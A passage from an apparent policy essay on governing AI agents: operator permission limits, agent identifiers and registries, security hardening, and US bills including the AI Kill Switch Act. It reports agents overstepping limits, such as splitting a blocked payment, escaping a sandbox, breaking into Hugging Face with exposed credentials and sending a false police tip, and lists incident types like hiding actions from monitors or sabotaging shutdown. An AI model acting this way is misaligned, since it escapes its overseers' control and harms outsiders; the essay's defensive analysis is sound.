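Tighter limits also take up more of people's time. Suppose the firm receives 300 invoices a month, of which 220 pass every test and 80 go to the finance manager. At five minutes each, those 80 take her about 6 hours and 40 minutes. If she lowers the limit from $2,000 to $500, perhaps only 90 invoices pass and she has to review 210, which takes 17 and a half hours. The lower limit reduces the largest single payment the agent could get wrong without her review by $1,500, but it adds nearly 11 hours to her work every month. She may also read each invoice less carefully, since NIST warns that people who see too many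 requests start to approve them by reflex.

Operator limits block useful work partly because agents choose plans that need more access than the task does. The invoice agent could translate the German invoice with software inside its container, or it could send the document to an outside service. Only the second plan needs permission to disclose the invoice. Zhou and Zhang would have the agent look for a plan π that satisfies A(π) ⊆ G, meaning that the plan requires only access the agent already has. The plan must also do the task well enough, so a translation that gets the amounts wrong wouldn't qualify. If no plan fits, the agent can ask for one specific addition. With an agent that plans this way, an operator that refused the outside service would lose very little.

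Zhou and Zhang also suggest letting an agent explore with limited access before it asks for more, and letting one approval cover several calls that carry out the same decision. Two of the systems in their survey, Prudentia and APPA, look for an acceptable way to continue when a rule blocks the first attempt. These ideas should reduce interruptions, but they can't help much when the task itself, such as paying invoices, needs a dangerous permission.

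### Where the rules fall short

A rule can only use information the operator has recorded. The timber invoice may match its purchase order even though the merchant delivered the wrong timber. The foreman knows this, but the policy engine can't act on it unless he has entered it in the accounting system. The firm could prevent the mistake by adding a rule that nobody pays for goods until someone records their arrival, but this would also delay payment whenever the foreman forgot to do the paperwork.

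Some systems try to supply the missing context by having a model write rules for each task, so that no one has to foresee every situation. Conseca, for example, derives its policies from context that the operator has marked as trusted. But Zhou and Zhang note that the protection depends on whether the rules keep the restriction that was intended in ordinary language. If a model does the translating, a model is again making part of the decision. That is still an improvement if the model sees only trusted text and a person can read the rule before it takes effect. A rule that a model writes after reading a stranger's email would provide very little protection.

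Permitted steps can also combine into a forbidden result. If the firm's rules limited only the size of each payment, an agent that couldn't pay $5,400 at once could pay $1,800 three times. It might do this without malice, treating the refusal as an obstacle to get around, much as the workplace assistant did when it skipped the request form. Similarly, an agent that is allowed to read a confidential file and to send email could leak the file by emailing its contents.

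Systems that keep a history can catch such sequences. The firm's rules stop the split payment because they forbid paying the same invoice twice, and CaMeL's record of sources could stop the leak. But a system can't connect steps it doesn't monitor. If the agent writes the file's contents into a shared document, and another company's agent emails the document a week later, the firm's software won't detect the leak.

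Careless initial permissions matter more than either weakness. Bhushan (2026) makes this point in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, using the UK AI Security Institute's incident, in which agents went out of scope with access they already had. A policy engine that allows everything by default can work as designed and stop nothing. The obvious remedy is to start with no permissions and add them as a task needs them. That takes longer to set up, and an operator under pressure to get an agent working will be tempted to start by allowing everything.

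The claim that a model can't overrule the software also needs qualifying, because some models can attack that software. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped the sandbox meant to contain them. NIST warns that even an agent with strictly limited permissions may exploit a weakness or find a forgotten credential. According to the National Law Review, the October guidance tells organisations to expect agents to find such gaps frequently. This is a reason to keep the policy engine on a separate machine and to use several limits that don't fail together. The invoice agent seems an easier case than the security tests, because OpenAI had removed its usual filters and set skilled attackers to work, while a building firm mostly has to worry about fraudulent emails and honest mistakes. But the difference may shrink if firms run their ordinary software on more capable models.

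The remaining problem is that operators may not want strict limits. The building firm has good reason to want them, because it loses its own money when the agent pays the wrong account. A company that sells agents has less reason, because its customers notice every refusal and approval request but seldom notice the disasters that limits prevent. When an agent harms outsiders, they bear much of the loss, which is the same gap in incentives that Zhang and Xu found for safety spending. NIST's August post describes early deployments as putting features and immediate value ahead of security, and calls this understandable given the pressure on the people in charge.

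Supporters of operator control have a partial answer to lax permissions. Much of the laxity comes from inconvenience, so suppliers could ship agents with narrow permissions and make it easy to add more one at a time. NIST makes a similar point about consumers, who will keep sharing their passwords until the secure way is easy. Business customers can ask to see the rules and test them before they buy, but the people an agent writes to and the websites it visits can't. They can't tell whether a careful policy engine approved a request or nobody checked it.

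## The case for agent identification and stronger online defences

Suppose Ravi runs an agent on his own laptop and asks it to book a restaurant table for four on Saturday. The first restaurant's website is slow to confirm, so the agent tries others, and by morning it has booked forty tables. Each restaurant sees one ordinary booking, Ravi is asleep, and no company is monitoring the agent, so nobody has enough information to notice the problem. A restaurant that did suspect something wouldn't know whom to tell.

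Supporters of agent identification think dealing with such failures requires shared arrangements, much as roads need number plates as well as careful drivers. They want websites to be able to recognise an agent, find out who is responsible for it and pass on a complaint. They usually accept that some agents will carry no identifier, so they also want online systems to be harder to break into. The Hugging Face break-in illustrates both needs. Hugging Face announced the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible, and OpenAI took days to recognise them as its own. But an agent that uses stolen credentials is unlikely to present a genuine identifier, so identification alone would probably not have stopped the attack.

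### Agent infrastructure

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use "agent infrastructure" to mean technical systems and shared protocols outside agents that shape how agents interact with the world. They compare training a model to behave well to training a driver, and infrastructure to traffic lights and roundabouts. They identify three functions for this infrastructure.

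The first is attribution, which means linking an action to an agent and to a person or company. For instance, an internet phone service could tag each call with the identity of whoever controls the agent, so that police could trace a scam. The person who answers wouldn't need to see the tag.

Online services could also use an "agent channel", which separates agents' traffic from everyone else's. If a malicious message began spreading from agent to agent, a booking service could close its agent channel while people continued to book by hand. Agents would need a reason to use the channel, such as a higher limit on requests.

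The last function is response, which covers detecting and repairing harm. A rollback system would let Ravi cancel 39 bookings with one request. Restaurants might resist because they couldn't rely on a booking that an agent can easily undo. Easy rollbacks could also make users careless, so Chan and colleagues suggest offering them only to people who pay for insurance.

Since that paper appeared, companies and standards bodies have worked mostly on attribution. Visa has a protocol that identifies agents to shops, according to *Provable Authority* (2026). The Agent Name Service ties an agent to an internet domain name, such as payments.example.com, and records registrations, updates and revocations in a log that outsiders can check. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, says the service has been running since November 2025. The Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects, has adopted it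 as an open standard, according to Biometric Update's *Linux Foundation unveils DNS-based identity standard for AI agents*. However, Agent Name Service's *Verifiable identity for AI agents* still describes the specifications as drafts.

Few agents identify themselves in a way that a website can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that seven published stable user-agent strings and network addresses. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests.

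Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents from different companies find each other and share work. Six of the 30 agents in the index supported it, all of them products for businesses. Each agent using the protocol presents a card describing itself, but *AIP* (2026), a proposal for a stricter system, points out that nothing verifies the card.

Response has made the least progress. The American Arbitration Association and several companies are introducing a protocol that lets agents find the terms of a deal and how to settle a dispute about it, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*. The IETF draft *Agent Auditing Architecture* (May 2026) proposes records that would let an investigator reconstruct the chain from a user's intention to an agent's action. The IETF declined a request for a session on this kind of traceability in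 July, according to the history in Kühlewind's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). A session did take place at its November meeting, which the digital identity consultant Heather Flanagan describes in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (2026).

This order of progress is a little unfortunate, because an identifier is useful only if many websites recognise it, whereas a rollback system helps the first company that builds one. Chan and colleagues made this point and suggested that anyone short of resources might start with infrastructure that doesn't depend on wide adoption.

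### What an identifier could contain

An agent identifier could be as simple as a random string, but a restaurant could learn nothing from the string without a way to look up information about the agent. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID made of an identifier and a set of attributes. The identifier refers to one instance of an agent, meaning one user's running session, rather than the whole product, because two people may use the same product when only one of their agents is malfunctioning or following an attacker's instructions.

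Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a more detailed design from an August workshop of 25 people from universities, AI companies, regulators and standards bodies. Combining the two proposals, the record for Ravi's agent might look like this:

| Part of the record | What it holds for Ravi's agent | Who might need it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A string that doesn't reveal his name | Every restaurant |
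| Components | The model, the tests it has passed and the company that supplied the agent | A site deciding whether to trust it |
| Principal | Ravi's legal identity | A court, if the agent does harm |
| Authorization | One table for four on Saturday, approved by Ravi | The restaurant taking the booking |
| Past incidents | Duplicate bookings last month | Booking sites |
| Related agents | A second agent that the first one started | An investigator |

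The last row matters because an agent can hand harmful work to other agents. In an example from Chan and colleagues, a user tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates several more agents with different companies to make them. If each call record includes a link to the original agent, police can follow the links back to the user. Police could probably find the user anyway by tracing network addresses, so Chan and colleagues claim only that IDs would save time in this case.

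Copying makes the record harder to keep. Unlike a person, an agent can split into several versions or merge with another. Chan and colleagues suggest that when a user reruns part of a session and the agent takes a different course, each branch should get its own identifier and a link to the original. They admit that a user could avoid the link by copying the text into a new session by hand.

### Who would issue it, and how it would lead to a person

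The company that runs an agent can create the identifier and keep the record. Chan and colleagues examine this arrangement in most detail, but it doesn't help with Ravi's agent, since he runs it himself. For people like him, Chan and colleagues suggest a free automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites the certificates they need for encrypted connections. Governments could also issue identifiers, and Estonia and China have announced plans for agent identities.

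Hadfield and colleagues prefer an independent registry. With a way to report problems added, it could work as follows:

1. Ravi proves who he is to the registry, which links his agent to him and issues a pseudonymous identifier.
2. The agent shows the identifier when it books a table. The restaurant can ignore it, check that it exists, or ask for selected parts of the agent's record.
3. On Saturday night, restaurants with empty tables report the identifier to the registry.
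4. The registry notices forty bookings for the same evening, warns Ravi and suspends the identifier.
5. If a restaurant sues, a court can order the registry to disclose his name.

The proposal calls these identifiers "pairwise". In existing identity standards, that usually means each service sees a different identifier for the same person, so two restaurants can't compare records and find that they had the same customer. This protects Ravi's privacy, but it also means that only the registry, not the restaurants, can connect the forty bookings. If he had one identifier everywhere, any group of websites could detect the problem, but they could also track him across the internet.

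An identifier can be used to catch harm that no single website can see only if someone can link an agent's actions across websites, so choosing who holds that power seems unavoidable. A registry with strict rules is probably a better choice than thousands of shops and advertisers, but its records would be very attractive to a thief or an overreaching government.

The identifier also has to belong to the agent that shows it. Chan and colleagues distinguish three attacks: changing an ID on its way to the website, inventing an ID and claiming that a trusted company issued it, and attaching a genuine ID to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures deal fairly well with the first two. To prevent the third, the system has to bind the ID to each thing the agent sends, because a copied ID would otherwise look valid.

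Even a correctly used identifier doesn't prove that an AI model sent a request. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity. This hardly matters for accountability, since Ravi should answer for his forty bookings whether a model or a script made them.

### Taking an identifier back

Revoking an identifier is different from withdrawing permission for a task. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) separates ownership, which binds an agent to the person responsible for it, from delegation, which gives it a temporary right to act. The delegation ends when it expires or the owner cancels it, much like Maya's token for the headphones. Ravi's agent might lose its permission to book on Saturday, but he would still be responsible for what it did with that permission.

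*Provable Authority* proposes that websites check that an approval is still current each time they rely on it. A cancellation would then take effect at once, but every action would take longer, and bookings would stop if the checking service failed.

When several people use one agent, cancelling one person's permission shouldn't cut off the rest. Zhou and Zhang describe VERA, a system that treats permissions as a network of links. If Ravi and his sister have both authorized a shared booking agent and Ravi withdraws, the agent keeps its access through her. This is sensible for ordinary withdrawals, but if the agent is malfunctioning, someone needs the power to cut every link at once.

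Revoking an agent's ID also doesn't switch the agent off. Ravi's laptop would keep sending requests, and only websites that require a valid ID would reject them. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, with IDs required mainly for large payments and for services that contact people. Elsewhere, agents without IDs would keep at least slower access. This protects people who have good reasons to remain anonymous, but it also lets an agent whose ID has been revoked keep using many websites.

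### Verifiable human delegation

An identifier shows a website's operator which agent is visiting, but the operator usually needs to know whether the agent is allowed to do what it requests. In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) argue that the internet needs a layer for authority. Before an agent acts, others should be able to find out who authorized it, exactly what that person allowed, for how long and under what conditions. The person should be able to withdraw the permission, and every action should be clearly traceable to a human or an organisation.

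The Model Context Protocol, Agent2Agent and the IETF's proposals each cover part of the problem. Komaitis and Chowdhury want the makers of these protocols to link them through a common principle, which they call "verifiable human delegation", and do not propose a new protocol of their own. They fear that the protocols will otherwise work together technically without any agreement on who is accountable. They also want users to be able to change agents, so that nobody depends on one company's agent for access to the internet.

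Suppose Ravi's agent asks a travel company's agent to arrange the whole evening, and that agent passes the dinner booking to a third agent. The restaurant should be able to verify that Ravi wanted one table, that he allowed his agent to pass on the job, and that neither of the other two agents widened the request. Digital signatures can carry that information from one agent to the next, but they can't settle who should pay if the second agent misinterprets the first agent's request. Komaitis and Chowdhury concede that such a chain could preserve a record of who did what while no one is held accountable.

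Governments are well short of this. At a November webinar covered in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, Marie Eichholtzer, a digital specialist at the World Bank, rated how well existing systems answer the questions a public service must ask:

| Question | Existing systems |
|---|---|
| Who is the person approving this? | Strong, through national ID |
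| On whose behalf is the agent acting? | Partial |
| May this person represent this company? | Weak |
| Does this action fall within the agent's authority? | "To be built" |

Eichholtzer's list of what each grant of authority should record is more concrete than the essay's principle. It includes the person the agent acts for, who granted the authority, who may use it, which acts it permits and whether the holder can pass it on. It also covers cases where two people must agree, such as the directors of a company. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group to work on such rules, but the group can't issue binding standards. NIST's project is also at an early stage. In November, NCCoE's *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* was still asking for comments on whether a demonstration would be useful.

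*AIP* lists seven properties that an agent identity system needs, and no existing system in its survey has more than four. The paper also proposes a rival system, which is a reason to make the list demanding, but even with a less demanding list, probably no current system would have every property.

### What identification costs the people behind agents

Flanagan illustrates the privacy problem with an airline, which can already see that somebody looked at flights. If an agent passes along its user's full instructions, the airline might also learn that the passenger has a medical condition, can't spend more than a certain amount, and is travelling to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about. These disclosures would come from an honest attempt to record what the user wanted and what the agent could do, not from hacking.

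Reliable identifiers make such details more revealing, because they let someone connect a person's medical searches with their job applications and shopping. Chan and colleagues worry that less anonymity would also endanger whistleblowers and discourage people from expressing new ideas. They add that attackers could use a leaked log of agents' activity to learn which users are worth targeting and which websites their agents visit, then plant a prompt injection on one of those sites.

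Some of this is avoidable because, as Flanagan points out, a service can check that an agent has permission for an action without knowing who gave it. The restaurant needs to know that somebody is responsible for the booking, but it doesn't need Ravi's name or a record of his other dinners. However, website operators like having more information than they need, and requiring agents to identify themselves everywhere makes it easy to ask for it.

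A stolen identifier could also get an innocent person into trouble. If Ravi's identifier turns up in a series of scams, he may have to prove that someone else used it, and he may not have the money or expertise to do so. Chan and colleagues therefore say an identifier should not be the only evidence in an investigation. Investigators might agree in principle but still rely too heavily on a name produced by a computer.

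Certificates of good behaviour can also mislead. Chan and colleagues recall TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. According to 2009 research they cite, websites with the certificate were significantly less trustworthy than those without it. Presumably the worst websites had the most to gain from being certified. An agent company with something to hide would have the same reason to seek out a lenient certifier.

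Finally, an agent can leave its identifier out or misdescribe itself. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes an agents.txt file with separate rules for personal agents, paying subscribers and crawlers that gather training data. It presents this as more than an honour system, because a server can apply the right rule automatically when a request includes its purpose. But if nothing verifies the stated purpose, a training crawler can claim to be a personal agent. Identification would then reduce privacy only for honest agents.

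### Making systems harder to break into

Websites and companies can protect themselves against an agent without knowing whose it is. OpenAI's agents started at Hugging Face by using login credentials that users had left exposed online, so securing exposed credentials is a good first step. The owner has to cancel and replace an exposed password or key, even after deleting the file that contained it, because someone may already have copied it. Platforms can help by searching public files for anything that looks like a key, which is easy for keys with a recognisable format.

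Narrow permissions limit what an intruder can do with a credential that nobody has cancelled. For example, a company's cloud server that resizes photographs needs only to read new photographs and save smaller copies. If its credential also opens the customer database, anyone who breaks into the server can take the customers' records. Cloud permissions often accumulate because adding one is quick and nobody is sure what will stop working if they remove one.

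Login tokens need their own protection. When someone logs in, an identity service issues a digitally signed token, which other services accept in place of the password. Anyone who steals the signing key can forge tokens for other people. MeriTalk reports that, in an attack cited by NIST, foreign actors used a stolen commercial key to forge tokens and took more than 60,000 emails from one US agency.

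On September 15, NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published final guidance on such attacks (NIST, 2026). It advises federal agencies and cloud companies on protecting signing keys, checking tokens properly, and managing tokens from issue to expiry. KPMG's summary of the earlier draft lists first steps such as finding out which signing keys exist, reviewing how services check tokens, and settling which tasks belong to the agency and which to its cloud provider. It also lists restricting each token to the service it is meant for, so that a token stolen from a calendar app can't be used to open the email system. The final version has only high-level advice about AI, but most of these measures work regardless of who holds the stolen token.

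A booking site could also limit each account to three reservations for the same evening, which would have stopped Ravi's agent if all forty restaurants had used that site. But an attacker can open more accounts. Chan and colleagues cite a US case in which someone generated music with software, streamed it through many fake accounts and defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars. Each account could have stayed within a modest limit. A limit per verified person would be much harder to evade, which is a fair argument for identifiers where bulk activity does serious harm.

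Websites can use detection to tell agents apart when they don't identify themselves. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a website that recorded how visitors connected, what their browsers sent, and how they typed and moved the mouse. They tested six agents, along with people and ordinary crawlers. Claude's and Gemini's agents had nearly identical network traffic but behaved differently on the page. Using all the signals together, the researchers' software identified every type of visitor correctly.

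That perfect score comes from a small set of known agents on the researchers' own website. Real websites would also get visits from new agents, updated versions and agents whose operators try to make them look human. Identification was also much weaker early in a visit. After three requests, the software's F1 score, which combines missed and mistaken identifications, was just over 60%. A website can slow a visitor down on that evidence, but blocking everyone the software suspected would turn away a lot of people.

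Blocking an AI company's own crawlers may not keep a website's content from that company. *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens* (2026) planted unique strings in web pages to work out which visitors supplied chatbots with content. Claude's answers drew on pages collected by the search company Brave's crawler, so a site that blocked only Anthropic's crawlers could still have had its content used in those answers.

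### A channel for reporting agents

Hugging Face couldn't tell whose agents had broken in. Chan and colleagues explain that the operator often won't know either, because it can watch its own agent but can't see what the agent's messages do to someone else's system. A reporting channel would send that information back to the operator. Ideally, it would accept reports from people and other agents, filter out false ones, and pass the rest to someone who can act.

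Their 2025 paper found existing reporting channels inadequate. Some AI companies paid people who reported security flaws, and several public databases collected reports of harm, but neither companies nor governments were obliged to respond. Companies may also fear that admitting an incident will damage their reputation. Aviation deals with this partly through confidential reports, which let airlines learn from near misses without publicly blaming whoever reported them.

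If an agent had no identifier, the victim could use the channel to send several developers the times of the attack and the network addresses and credentials used, and each developer could search its records for a match. This kind of evidence can work, since OpenAI eventually recognised its own agents by the Hugging Face credentials in their stored files. The developers would have to search promptly and report any match, and the victim would need some protection against exposing its weaknesses to every company it contacted.

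False reports are a serious problem for such a channel. An agent can write a convincing complaint in seconds, and an attacker could submit thousands to bury a real one or to get a competitor suspended. Requiring reporters to identify themselves would reduce false reports, but it would also discourage employees from reporting their own company's agent, so a good channel probably needs a separate confidential route.

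### Early access for defenders

A model that can find weaknesses in software can help both attackers and defenders. Supporters of early access want developers to give a strong new model to security teams and software maintainers before releasing it widely, so that they can find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same help. Developers may have to relax filters for these users, because a filter that blocks the analysis of an attack can also hinder someone trying to prevent one.

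There is good reason to think language models can help defenders. Chan and colleagues cite 2024 work by Google's Big Sleep team as evidence that models can help catch vulnerabilities in real-world code. After a weakness is found, somebody must still confirm it, write a repair that doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. A programme that reports 1,000 discoveries and 100 repairs has left 900 weaknesses open and created a list of them that would be useful to attackers. The most informative results are therefore how many weaknesses the defenders repaired and how long the repairs took to reach users, compared with similar software outside the programme.

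Early access can also favour the organisations that need it least. A bank has a security team ready to use a new model, while the volunteer who maintains a small piece of software inside the bank's systems may never hear of the programme. Giving the volunteer access solves only part of the problem. Suppose she spends ten hours a week checking 20 reports of possible weaknesses, at half an hour each. If defenders with better models send her 60, she needs 30 hours a week on top of her job. A programme that also paid for repairs would help her much more than one that only found problems.

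### Who pays for the defences

Hardening generally puts the burden of protection on potential victims, who didn't choose to release the more capable agents that put them at risk. A hospital can't easily switch off a scanner to update it, and an extra login check may delay a nurse in an emergency. Small websites may have nobody who understands cloud permissions. Volunteers already have to deal with agents' mistakes. For example, a maintainer had to reject malicious code that came from a UK AI Security Institute test.

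Identification burdens these groups less if it is optional, as Hadfield and colleagues intend. But if a booking platform requires identifiers, a small agent maker may have to pay for registration, and a person who can't or won't register may lose access. The World Bank advises public services to keep a non-digital route, which would protect some of those people, but private companies have less reason to follow that advice.

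The cost of stronger defences is easier to justify because they also stop human attackers. The attackers who took the 60,000 emails needed a stolen key, not an AI agent, and better protection for keys would help against both people and agents. Stronger defences also work against an agent that someone runs on a private computer in another country, beyond the reach of registries and regulators. Once a password is cancelled, that agent can't use it, whether or not its owner follows the rules.

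Service providers can also do much of the work for the hospital or the volunteer. A cloud company can give new servers narrow permissions by default, and a platform that hosts code can detect exposed keys for millions of users at once. The September token guidance takes this approach by addressing cloud providers as well as the agencies that use them. Small organisations will still have some work to do, since a provider can't know which permissions a particular clinic needs or replace its old machines. But secure defaults reach people who will never read a security guide, most of whom would otherwise have done nothing.

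## The case for limits set by government

A cloud company can give new servers narrow permissions, and an AI developer can watch its tests as they run, but these steps are usually voluntary. People who want government limits think this leaves outsiders poorly protected. An outsider has no contract with the operator to enforce and can't punish it by taking their business elsewhere.

Suppose a developer could monitor a series of tests for $2 million. The monitoring would prevent $6 million of expected damage, $1 million of it to the developer and $5 million to other people. The monitoring is worth three times its cost, but a developer that counts only its own losses won't pay for it. A developer that also counts other people's losses would still worry that a rival without monitoring could release its model sooner. A law that requires every developer to monitor its tests removes both problems.

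Recent disclosures give this argument some support. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, by the co-founder of a security company, counts roughly 30 cases, disclosed by four developers between July and October 2026, in which agents took unauthorized actions during training or tests. About half the cases reached an outside party. OpenAI notified Australia of one breach 84 days after it happened, and a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. The companies deserve credit for disclosing these cases, but they chose when to do so, and outsiders can't tell what they haven't disclosed.

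US policy has so far relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In September, six technology companies promised in a White House accord to use internal controls and outside auditors. They risk embarrassment but no penalty if they break this promise.

### Standards for finding and stopping agents

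The Stop Rogue AI Act would have the government write a standard and use its own purchasing to spread it. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it in September. NIST would have a year from enactment to publish standards for organisations that have agents on their networks. According to the Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), the standards would explain how to:

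- keep a continuous inventory of every agent on the organisation's systems;
- verify who built and who operates each one, without relying on the vendor's word;
- watch agents in real time for prompt injection, data theft and behaviour outside their limits;
- allow, deny or revoke an agent's access at any moment.

A hospital, for example, might have one agent that a doctor installed on a laptop and another built into scheduling software the hospital bought. Its security staff may not know about either. With an inventory, they could see both, learn that the doctor's agent can open patient records, and block it.

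Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, with pressure only on federal contractors to meet them. That falls short of Gottheimer's claim, quoted in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), that the bill "puts a driver's license on every AI agent operating in this country". Pressure on contractors can still change the wider market, since a company that builds an inventory tool for federal contracts will want to sell it to hospitals too. Several of the bill's supporters, such as Palo Alto Networks and GoDaddy, sell security or identity services, so they stand to gain from it.

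The bill mostly protects network owners. It would do less to protect a restaurant that receives forty false bookings from an AI agent, because the agent runs on someone else's machine and would not appear in any inventory the restaurant can see.

Senator Mark Warner's proposed AI AGENT Act would limit websites as well as agents. It would let verified agents use major online platforms if they act in consumers' best interests and protect consumers' personal information, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). This resembles the certified delegation that Zhang and Xu propose, with Congress creating the right of access.

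### The AI Kill Switch Act

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give an official the power to stop a few very large AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on July 23. It would cover a system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices, and only if the company offers the system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses are exempt.

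The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), acting through CISA, would require these companies to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, end users' access to it, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. A company would also have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it. There are four kinds:

- something sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
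- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
- the system hides a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- the system escapes control, which means that it pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

Only the second kind requires any damage. The fourth could be very broad, because an agent that deletes the wrong files could count as pursuing an unintended goal. The bill lists more serious examples, such as disobedience in critical infrastructure or an agent gaining access to its own model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but it doesn't limit the definition to them.

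After an incident, an order would work like this:

1. The Secretary of Homeland Security consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that a covered incident has occurred.
2. The Secretary orders the company to take action in proportion to the incident, up to a full shutdown.
3. The company complies as soon as practicable, preserves the model's weights and records, tells users how the order affects them, and confirms that it has obeyed. DHS then checks, by inspection if necessary, and the Secretary reports to Congress.
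4. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force meanwhile. If the Secretary doesn't answer within five days, the answer is no.
5. The company has 60 days from the order to ask a federal appeals court to review it.

A company that breaks the Act's ordinary rules could owe up to $2 million a day. Defying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, or $200 million over ten days. For a company that only just meets the revenue threshold, $200 million would be 40% of a year's income from the system.

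### The Kill Switch Act and the Hugging Face break-in

The bill appeared two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents it as a way to deal with systems that could cause catastrophic harm. But the bill might not have applied to that break-in, because a covered incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" and the agents were undergoing a security test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes this problem and adds that the breach involved a model OpenAI had not released. The timing may explain the poor fit, since the text on Lieu's website is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

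DHS could still argue for covering it. The bill defines red-teaming as testing "in a controlled environment", and agents that have reached the public internet are no longer in one. OpenAI could answer that the bill also excludes "other structured testing", which it doesn't define.

The Act may not cover the unreleased research model. OpenAI sells other systems that probably meet both thresholds, but it wasn't selling this one. The model falls outside the Act if the revenue test applies to each system separately, but may fall inside if the test applies to the company's large systems together. A court might not need to decide which reading is right, because GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does sell, also played a smaller part in the attack.

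Even if the Act had applied, the July break-in might not have become known any sooner. OpenAI identified its own agents by July 20, so a report would have been due on August 4, but the company went public on July 21. A shutdown order would have come a week after the intrusion ended.

The Act might have helped more on May 26, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet against the rules. One agent from that period was completing a spreadsheet, which is hard to call a security test. If such behaviour counted as a loss of control and the Act covered the model, DHS would have had a report by June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. DHS staff would still have had to understand the report and act on it, and the bill doesn't require anyone to warn likely victims.

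DHS couldn't fix the testing gap by itself, because the bill lets it revise which companies and systems count but not what counts as an incident. Congress could fix it in one sentence, by excluding only tests whose effects stay inside the test environment. As the exclusion is written, it's also unclear whether the Act would cover the break-ins from Anthropic's tests. The Act wouldn't cover those from the UK AI Security Institute's tests, because a government institute doesn't earn $500 million from selling a model.

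### Who may halt a model

Two other proposals would let the government act before an incident. The FRONTIER Act, from Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. According to Crowell & Moring, the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order against a model's development, deployment or internal use if it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". The bill therefore covers even models used only within the laboratory, but the Hugging Face break-in would probably not have been catastrophic enough to justify an order.

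Anthropic confirmed in October that it was circulating a draft bill among lawmakers. The bill also sets a high threshold for coverage, and it adds outside evaluators. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) relates it to a June framework that covers developers of very large models if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These developers would have to test their models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents. The evaluators would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if they found an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that developers could pay the evaluators directly, provided that the payment didn't depend on the result.

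The government could block a model only to prevent a disaster that was both foreseeable and imminent, with either more than 50 people dead or severely injured or losses above $1 billion. The danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model that gets out of its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also have to ask a federal judge in Washington to order the halt, and no other federal agency could order one.

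| Proposal | What triggers a halt | Whom it covers | What an official may do | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Nothing, since it creates standards | Federal agencies and contractors, with voluntary standards for others | NIST writes the standards | Introduced in the House |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident that has already happened | Sellers of systems that cost over $100 million in computing and earned at least $500 million in a year | DHS orders a slowdown, suspension or shutdown | In the House Homeland Security Committee |
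| FRONTIER Act | An imminent catastrophic risk | Developers that train models above 10^26 operations | The Commerce Secretary suspends or restricts a model | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Anthropic's draft | An imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or over 50 deaths or severe injuries | The largest developers | The Commerce Department asks a judge | Private draft |

Anthropic has a clear interest in making a halt difficult, because it would be subject to its own proposal and the government had forced it to suspend models in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, The Straits Times reports. Baker Botts notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. This suggests that judges would rarely see a case, though the power could still be useful because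 the draft's test is imminent danger, not past harm.

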